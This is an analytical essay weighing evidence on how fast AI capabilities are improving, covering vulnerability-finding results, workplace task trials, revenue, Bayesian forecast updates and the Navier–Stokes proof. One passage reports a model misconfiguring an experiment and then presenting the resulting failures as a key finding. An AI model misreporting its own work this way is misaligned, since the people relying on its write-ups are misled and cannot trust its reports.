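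Later reports weaken that inference. According to VulnCheck, the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine. Some minor flaws may therefore have been present when Mythos Preview searched curl in May, unless they were in newer code. A heavily searched program is a good test for abilities that earlier tools lacked, but if few flaws remain, even a much better model can find only a few more.

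Mozilla released 61 security fixes for Firefox in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, and attributed the jump to its work with Mythos Preview, as Cyber Daily (2026) reports. Shortly before, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

Firefox is the closest thing here to a before-and-after comparison on the same code, and it suggests a real improvement. But the comparison is not controlled, because Mozilla's team was working "around the clock" and some of the 423 fixes may have been for flaws that Mythos Preview did not find. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks, but those models included OpenAI's. AWS specifically credited Mythos Preview,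 saying it was better than earlier models, even on some of AWS's best-tested code. All three companies had early access through Glasswing, so they are not disinterested sources.

XBOW also had early access and compared six frontier models on attacks against web applications. It reported results as odds of success, which make differences between high success rates look large. For example, going from 90% to 95% success raises the odds from 9 to 19. Epoch AI could not confirm further details of the test with XBOW.

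The number of flaws a buyer can find also depends on price. Suppose one model succeeds on 60% of attempts at $200 each, and another on 20% at $50 each. The first costs about $333 per success and the second $250, so someone with a fixed budget could find more flaws with the weaker model, unless it keeps failing on the same targets. The stronger model can still find flaws that the weaker one never will.

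### The same code, budget and reviewers

Researchers could separate capability from effort by giving an old model and a new one the same code, instructions and budget. Reviewers who did not know which model had produced each report would count the distinct flaws they could confirm. The researchers would repeat the test with several budgets. If the old model caught up when given a larger budget, effort could explain much of the surge. If it stopped finding new flaws while the new model kept finding them, the new model would have a capability the old one lacked.

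Two tests by Anthropic partly fit this design. In the open-source crash test, Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many low-level crashes as Opus 4.6. Both models were tested on the same code, but the test counted crashes rather than distinct flaws that a reviewer had confirmed. The other test is Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz benchmark, which Epoch AI in June called perhaps the closest thing to an unsaturated test of discovery. That benchmark also measures exploitation, however.

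If the crash results carried over to real flaws, they would explain a two- to fourfold rise. The rise at the 21 organisations was fivefold by July, and more searching and later models would then account for the difference. This is the most plausible reading of the evidence, though it is very uncertain how much of the rise came from capability and how much from effort.

Any large software project could run a small version of the full comparison by giving Opus 4.6 and a current model the same budget to search a copy of its code from before April 2026. Many of the flaws in that copy now have published fixes, which would make the models' reports easier to check. To guard against memorisation, the project should score separately the flaws that became public after the current model's training data ended.

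## Tests on real work, where benchmarks can overstate capability

A vulnerability report improves security only after someone confirms and fixes the flaw, and by November maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Other jobs also include steps that most benchmarks leave out, such as working out what a client wants or noticing that a result makes no sense. A model's scores on a trend chart may therefore rise quickly even if it still can't do the work the chart seems to describe. If the gap between scores and useful work is growing, the charts overstate the pace of useful progress, which is the opposite of benchmark lag.

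### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

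Epoch AI graded the results against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

The models may have met mostly the easier items, so the 65% doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who trusted the write-up would have been misled, however well Astra had done the rest of the task.

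An average score can also rise for a long time before any task passes. Suppose a task has 20 independent rubric items and passes only if the work meets all of them. A model that meets each item 65% of the time would pass about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95% per item, it would pass more than one time in three. As with software exploits, steady progress on the parts can barely change the pass rate at first and then raise it quickly.

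In November, Hong reported that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch AI employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the ECI, which were both about five months ahead of the index's trend.

The result is weaker evidence of how fast models are improving, partly because the October trial left out a task that a model had learned to do. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task and now partly automates it in daily work. If Epoch AI kept removing solved tasks, the best models would always fail the remaining ones, however much of the job they had taken over. In February, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate the tasks in Ho's own job, and AI failed all of them.

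### Judgement tasks and rejected code

METR has found similar weaknesses in research work. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement in their November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. (METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September.) Meanwhile, the time horizon on mostly checkable tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

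Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff, or the two findings would conflict. Grades like these show that models are improving but not how fast, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

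Agents did equally poorly on a larger research task. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked them to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gain, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

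Comparing an AI's result with a published paper sets a high bar, because researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked. A typical researcher given the same problem and budget might also fall well short of the paper. Testing some people under the same conditions would show how much of the shortfall is specific to AI.

Even in software, where automatic grading works best, METR found that maintainers would reject many code changes that pass automated tests. A test checks whether the code behaves correctly in the cases the test's author thought of. A maintainer also considers whether other people can read the code, whether it fits the rest of the project and whether it will cause trouble later.

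Such rejections don't necessarily distort a trend. If maintainers reject the same share of every model's passing changes, test scores are too high but still show the right rate of progress. The chart overstates progress only if newer models pass more tests by writing code that maintainers like less, and understates it if they write cleaner code.

### Freelance projects and faster research

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen faster than those on most measures of practical work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Reviewers judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model scored 41.3% and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6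 Astra each scored about 21%.

The index judges the finished work, so an automatic grader's blind spots cannot explain this rise. The size of the rise is harder to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can show which of two models is better without showing how much better. If many freelance projects are similarly difficult, a modest gain in ability could let a model complete many more of them. Fable 5.2 still failed to match the professional on nearly 59% of projects.

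The index conflicts less with Epoch AI's October trial than it first appears to. In that trial, GPT-6 Astra produced nothing that Epoch AI would have accepted unchanged. If each of the 11 tasks had been as easy for it as an average freelance project, it would still have had about a 7% chance of failing them all. The tasks were probably harder, though, because a freelancer typically works from a brief, while an employee has to pick up unwritten standards, such as what a good chart looks like at that organisation.

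Another way to measure usefulness is to time people working with and without AI. Their own estimates are unreliable, since an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up. These timed comparisons have become hard to run as developers have become less willing to work without AI. By February 2026, METR was exploring other approaches, such as automatically analysing transcripts of coding agents' work.

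METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing two models. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

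The two models were released only about four months apart, so this is a large practical gain. But the difference between the finished scripts may be much smaller than the difference in time. For example, if the Opus 4.6 group had cut the running time by 40% after 4.4 hours and by 44% by the end, the Fable 5 group would need only a 44% cut at 4.4 hours to count as 1.8 times as fast.

The task's goal is also easy to measure, so the pilot shows that better models help people with checkable work. It does not show whether people with Fable 5 would choose better research questions, and it cannot show how either group compares with people working without AI.

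### What revenue can show

Revenue provides another check on capability, because few companies would keep spending more on models that were good only at tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it the hardest measure to game. Excluding Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business, the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

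Even that acceleration could happen without any company growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in a year if Anthropic starts with a tenth of the total, and 6.8-fold if it starts with half. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep its pace once it could no longer grow by taking customers from OpenAI.

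Anthropic's revenue growth did speed up in the first quarter of 2026, when revenue tripled. Todd doubted that this could last, because there was too little computing power to meet demand. A company short of chips may have to turn customers away, and its revenue then reflects its chip supply more than the capability of its models.

Revenue also depends on how many people have started using AI. If twice as many companies bought the same model, revenue would double. In another October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reported that near-daily AI use had more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Falling prices can hold revenue down, because customers can get more work from AI without spending more. Rising revenue is good evidence that customers find the models useful, but it doesn't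 measure how fast capability is improving.

### Why benchmarks and usefulness come apart

Part of the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work comes from how people build benchmarks. Hong and her co-authors note that many benchmarks compare new models with old ones rather than with people, and that most consist of tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models to do well on particular tests. Reinforcement learning widens the gap because it works best on answers that a program can check, while some real work, such as choosing a research direction, may take months to evaluate.

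This explanation has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites Ryan Greenblatt's view that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its own analysis looked for task properties that would account for models' uneven performance and found little or no support for any of the proposed explanations. The paper attributes this mostly to the limits of its method and data, but also treats the result as some evidence that simple, measurable properties cannot describe what models are good at.

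Single-try scores can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. For comparison, a model that is right 97% of the time would get five independent tries in a row right 86% of the time.

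Even a 3% error rate can be expensive for an employer if nobody knows which answers are wrong, because someone then has to check them all. The exam probably overstates how often models fail at ordinary easy questions, since its creators started from questions that some model had already got wrong. But nearly three-quarters of the errors involved visual perception, which the programming and mathematics tests behind the main trend charts hardly measure. A model could therefore look reliable on those charts and still misread a diagram at work.

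Tests like Epoch AI's can also understate usefulness, because they give the model one attempt and no help. The value of a model that scores 65% depends on how quickly a person can find its mistakes. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours. If checking a model's draft takes two hours and repairing it takes three, the employee saves five hours, even though the draft fails the test. If the mistakes are hard to spot and checking takes eight hours instead of two, the employee spends an hour more than the task would have taken without the model.

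Even a model that passes tests on real work may have little effect at first. Companies have to reorganise work, give the model access to their systems and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. On that view, weak economic effects today would not show that the capability charts are wrong.

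### A low level or a slow rate

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Many of the results fit this pattern. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

But the gap can grow even if models improve quickly at open-ended work. Suppose models can handle checkable tasks that take a person 40 hours but open-ended tasks that take only an hour and a quarter, and that the horizon for checkable tasks doubles every 131 days. The table shows what would happen over a year if the horizon for open-ended tasks doubled every 131 days or every 262 days.

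| | Now | In a year, same rate | In a year, half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks | 40 hours | 276 hours | 276 hours |
| Open-ended tasks | 1.25 hours | 8.6 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Lag behind checkable tasks | 22 months | 22 months | 28 months |

If capability on open-ended work grows at the same rate as capability on benchmarks, the gap between them grows from 39 hours to 267, but open-ended work stays 22 months behind. If it grows at half the rate, models fall further behind on open-ended work but still become more than twice as capable at it. They would fail a test with a ten-hour standard in every column.

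The dispute is therefore about whether the lag in months is growing. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is. Naam compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on how models perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every 131 days, performance on real work lags the chart by about 22 months at OpenAI and 23 months at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart predicts.

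*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate implies a 50% horizon of two to three hours, compared with about a work week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new tasks. The gap is about four doublings, or 17 months, somewhat smaller than Naam's. Requiring 80% success probably widens the gap because agents are so uneven at real work. OpenAI found that they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to serve models.

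The rise from 23% to 46% also gives a rough estimate of how fast the horizon grew. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.7, as in the earlier example of METR's curve, the horizon doubled about 1.5 times in seven months, or once every 4.7 months, which is close to the 131-day line. The estimate is rough because staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. The gains may also have come mostly before June, or mostly on harder tasks while failures on easy ones persisted, and either would fit Naam's finding.

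The best reply to the chasm argument is that models may be far behind on open-ended work but not improving at it much more slowly than on benchmarks. Models have become better at designing evaluations, and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply even though a simple program can't grade its projects. Neither result proves that the lag is constant. METR's evaluation grades are too coarse to give a rate, and the freelance projects may still be better specified than most of an employee's work. There is strong evidence that benchmark scores overstate how close models are to replacing a skilled employee, but much weaker evidence that they overstate how fast models are improving.

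An organisation could test this by giving models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 the same set of its past assignments and mixing their work with that of its own staff. Reviewers who did not know the source of each piece would record whether they would accept it unchanged and, if not, how long it took to fix. The organisation would keep the assignments that models had already mastered and time people on all of them, so that it could calculate a horizon for each model. It could then compare when models reached horizons of, say, two, four and eight hours on METR's chart with when they reached them on the assignments. A constant lag would mean that the chart had the right slope but was too high, while a growing lag would mean that progress on real work was slower than the chart implied.

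## How far one demonstration should move a forecast

Published forecasts from the past two years show how hard it is to decide how much a score above the trend line should change a prediction. One researcher lowered a key probability and then nearly doubled it eight months later. A forecasting group that barely changed its dates in August 2026 moved them much earlier in November.

### Revisions from August 2025 to November 2026

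Ryan Greenblatt began 2025 with a 25% probability that AI would be able to do all of AI research and development without people by the start of 2029. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt cut this to 15%, and cut the probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why. Greenblatt had thought a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than in 2024 but well short of the pace needed for AI to do month-long tasks reliably by 2028.

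GPT-5 got too much of the blame for the forecast revision. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the model was on trend but the public saw it as a flop. Greenblatt told a reader of Redwood Research's blog that the revision came mostly from the year's other evidence.

In April 2026 Greenblatt reversed an earlier cut and raised the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Much of the evidence was that models could now often complete huge software engineering (SWE) projects when the results were easy to check. After two large revisions in 16 months, the estimate was only slightly above where it had started.

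Ajeya Cotra had to revise her forecast even sooner. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours.

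On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra gave more weight to the individual tasks than to the 12-hour estimate. Of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. But she kept her probability that AI R&D would be fully automated in 2026 at 10%, because research also takes judgement and creativity.

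She may have been right that her old forecast was too low, but raised it so far that the new one turns out to be further off. If the work week that Faisal reported for recent models means 40 hours, the horizon in November was 0.7 doublings above her January median and at least 1.3 doublings below her February guess. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, regularly revises its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

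Less than three months later, METR published its assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, roughly meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

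The evidence in one assessment moved the researcher Tom Davidson strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI R&D soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after AI R&D is automated (*Updates from METR report*, 2026).

An explosion needs a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, that labour produces more useful research even if computing power is limited, and the research produces better models. Davidson thought METR's evidence was strong for the link from better models to labour. But a doubling of progress without a shortage of computing power didn't show that progress could double again. The doubling is even weaker evidence on this point if, as Tadepalli argues, Anthropic's computing power for experiments had also grown quickly.

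### One surprising score in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast. For two competing explanations,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are how much more probable one explanation was than the other before the evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds.

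Greenblatt's revisions can be read this way. The drop from 25% to 15% lowers the odds from 0.33 to 0.18, which means treating the evidence of 2025 as about half as likely if full automation was coming by 2029 as it would be otherwise. The later rise from 15% to just under 30% means treating the newer evidence as more than twice as likely if full automation was coming by then.

A score far above a trend line can justify a much larger change in beliefs about the trend itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the old trend is continuing, a 10% chance of a level jump and a 10% chance of a slope change. A new model then scores so far above the line that the old trend would produce such a result only 1% of the time, while a jump or a new slope would each produce it 30% of the time.

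| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the result | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 80% | 1% | 0.8% | 12% |
| Level jump | 10% | 30% | 3% | 44% |
| Slope change | 10% | 30% | 3% | 44% |

Each posterior is the number in the fourth column divided by that column's total, 6.8%. In odds form, the prior odds were 8 to 1 in favour of the old trend over a level jump. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 1 to 30 gives posterior odds of 8 to 30, which favour the level jump.

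A single demonstration above the trend line is equally likely whether capabilities jumped once or began rising faster. A forecaster who gave these two explanations even odds beforehand should therefore still give them even odds. The result is a reason to doubt the old line, but it doesn't show how steep the new one is. A forecaster who draws a steeper line through the surprising point is assuming that capabilities are now rising faster.

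The table also leaves out the possibility that the test was faulty, for example because the model had memorised the answers. Suppose the forecaster had given this a 5% chance, reducing the other three priors in proportion, and that a faulty test would produce such a score 30% of the time. After the score is seen, the probability of a faulty test rises to about 19%, which is a reason to check the test as well as the trend.

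The AI Futures Project's model gave a 4% chance that the speed-up would really be 1.7-fold, but the evidence is METR's estimate of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, to which the model must have given a higher probability than to 1.7. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is good reason to change the forecast, but by less than a precise measurement of 1.7 would justify.

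### What the next two models can add

The next models can separate a jump from a new slope, because only a new slope makes the lead over the old line keep growing. To continue the example, suppose a later model's lead has these probabilities under each explanation:

| Later model's lead | Old trend | Level jump | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| About the same as the first model's | 15% | 60% | 30% |
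| Clearly larger | 5% | 20% | 60% |

The forecaster starts from 12%, 44% and 44% and applies Bayes' rule once for each new model.

| Next two models | Old trend | Level jump | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both leads clearly larger | Under 1% | 10% | 90% |
| One larger, one about the same | 1% | 40% | 60% |
| Both about the same | 1% | 79% | 20% |
| Little or no lead for either | 77% | 18% | 5% |

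Two models that agree are fairly convincing evidence, but the forecast changes little if they disagree. The calculation assumes the two tests are independent, so the second model adds less than the table indicates if both come from one company or are tested on the same nearly saturated benchmark. A model released a year after the surprise is more informative than one released after three months.

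Greenblatt faced this problem in August 2025. The faster doubling that year was also consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by progress close to the historical rate. Greenblatt forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, but METR's later estimates have been much shorter.

The AI Futures Project's November analysis shows that a second data point can also move a forecast later. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Many of the runs excluded by this second requirement had been accelerating more steeply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

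### The most striking of ten comparisons

The 1% in the example is correct only if the forecaster chose the comparison before seeing the score. In practice, a new model is run on dozens of tests, and its developer, reviewers and journalists tend to pick the most impressive result.

Suppose someone made ten independent comparisons and reported only the most striking. Under the old trend, the chance that at least one would be this far above its line is

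1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

If 9.6% replaces 1% and the figure for each of the other two explanations stays at 30%, the old trend becomes the most probable explanation, at 56%, although the same score nearly ruled it out before. A level jump and a slope change get 22% each.

This calculation favours the old trend because it ignores that ten comparisons also give a real jump or a new slope more chances to produce a striking result. If those chances were independent too, the 30% would rise to 97% and the old trend's probability would fall to 28%. Keeping the 30% makes sense if a real change would affect all ten tests or none of them, perhaps because they all measure one skill. The right answer usually lies between 28% and 56%, and readers can narrow the range by finding out how many comparisons there were and whether the others moved in the same direction.

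An analyst can avoid most of the problem by naming the main test in advance, as Epoch AI did in its April study. If no main test was named, a forecaster should look at all the results together. Ten scores slightly above trend may be better evidence of acceleration than one score far above trend and nine close to it.

### What the Navier–Stokes proof established

Some of the most striking results of 2026 were demonstrations, in which an AI did something no AI had done before, rather than points on a chart. A demonstration proves that an AI can do the task at least once, at some cost. It doesn't show how often the AI would succeed, how reliably it would do so under other conditions, or what the next success would cost.

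In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would break down. The agents proved that it can if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid, and wrote a version of the proof that a computer could check.

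OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at the same time and reached a solution 88 hours after the first ones started. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked for 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for a single agent. They produced about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

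Some forecasts can be settled by a single proof. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. The proof settled both questions, even if later attempts fail.

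The demonstration is weak evidence of a success rate. Even one success in one run would be compatible with any true rate above about 5%, and the Navier–Stokes solution came from a wider effort in which OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. After the agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out friction, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. More than half of the roughly 300 billion tokens used in the whole effort went to work other than the Navier–Stokes solution.

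The number of agent-hours the next proof will need is just as hard to estimate. The Euler result took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. That is less than 1% of the figure for Navier–Stokes, a closely related problem, so neither number can be treated as typical for a famous open problem. OpenAI also did not report whether 1,000 agents would have been enough, or whether 10,000 would succeed again from a fresh start.

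OpenAI's staff contributed too. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, showed them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. They started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, which suggested the effort might pay off. The rumour turned out to be about work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says nobody looked at their work, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The proof is therefore better evidence of what the model and OpenAI's staff could do together than of what the model could do alone.

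A forecaster also has to check exactly what a demonstration showed. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) explains that the official rules allow an outside force but that most specialists wanted an answer without one. Within weeks, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method could not be extended to the unforced case. Buckmaster and Alpöge settled the unforced case in November with a different, heavily AI-assisted proof, which Terence Tao (November 2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. A forecast about the prize was therefore resolved in September, before a forecast about the question specialists cared about most.

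Evidence of how often AI succeeds comes from the results that follow a first demonstration. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems, which makes it very unlikely that the first success was a lucky exception. But to calculate a success rate, a forecaster would also need to know how many problems the agents tried and failed to solve. Anthropic's Firefox test was more informative here because the company reported Mythos Preview's attempts as well as its successful exploits.

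### How often technologies jump

The Bayesian example used a prior of 10% for a level jump, which can be roughly checked against the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. A jump counted as large if it was worth at least 100 years, and as robust if the new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

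Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. On average, such jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. Neither of the two AI trends, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. The image recognition trend had only two earlier years of results to compare with AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many people regard as a turning point.

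These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But some of the records covered only short periods, so the researchers may have missed some jumps.

The study found 14 large, robust jumps, and 20 robust jumps of at least ten years, or 88 including less certain ones. Scaling the 1.4% by those totals suggests that between 2% and 9% of new points were jumps of ten years or more. If the true rate is near 2%, a prior of 10% is too high. If a level jump and a slope change each start at 2% and the old trend at 96%, the same surprising score leaves the old trend at 44% and the other two at 28% each.

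Ten years is a very long time in AI, where the surprises on the charts have been months ahead of trend. A seven-month lead on a trend little more than a year old might be as unusual as a lead of decades on a centuries-old trend, or much less unusual. The study can't show which. It is stronger evidence against assuming that every surprise is a jump than for any exact prior.

It also shows that jumps and new slopes can arrive together, a possibility missing from the example's three separate explanations. In 1987 a new superconducting material raised the maximum operating temperature by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. The number of books produced in Western Europe had doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. But progress can also stall after a jump. The Egyptian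 pyramids greatly raised the record for the tallest structure, and then nobody built anything taller than the tallest of them for nearly 4,000 years.

The measured size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time on an exponential curve of ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which had already been bending upward. A forecaster who calls a new AI model a break in the trend should check that it is also a break on the other curves that fit the earlier data.

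### When waiting is expensive

Waiting for two more models may seem reckless if the new model could be dangerous. If time horizons have started doubling every two months, they will grow 16-fold during an eight-month wait, and it may be too late to prepare by the time the evidence is clear.

That is a good argument for acting early, but it is not a reason to believe in a faster trend before the evidence supports it. A precaution is worth taking if

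probability of the danger × loss prevented > cost of the precaution.

After the surprising score in the example, the probability of a slope change is 44%, so a precaution against it is worth taking at once if it costs less than 44% of the loss it would prevent. Under the simplified correction for ten comparisons, that limit falls to 22%, which still justifies many measures. A company could patch its software faster, and a testing body could start work on harder tasks, without first deciding which explanation was right.

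The disagreement is mostly about drastic measures. Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's assessment by calling for developers to pause or substantially slow frontier AI, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. Someone who thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is only 20% likely could still support a pause because the possible loss is so large, and someone who agrees with their dates could oppose it, for example because they doubt other countries would follow. The argument is clearer if people state the probability and the stakes separately. A forecaster who raises the probability to make others act will have a harder time persuading them after a few false alarms.

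Organisations can also decide in advance what score from a later model would confirm a slope change, and how they will respond. They can then act quickly when the evidence arrives, and they can't easily move the threshold after seeing the score.

### The record of forecasting too low

Forecasters who were cautious about fast progress have often been wrong. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on geopolitical questions, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. In one forecasting panel, most participants expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

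Todd's own forecasts were too low as well. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

A forecast halfway between two trends can be one that neither supports. A one-hour horizon grows to about 11 hours in two years if it doubles every seven months, and to 64 hours if it doubles every four. The midpoint on a logarithmic chart is 26 hours. It would be more useful to give both the 11-hour and 64-hour forecasts with a probability for each, and to update those probabilities as new models come out.

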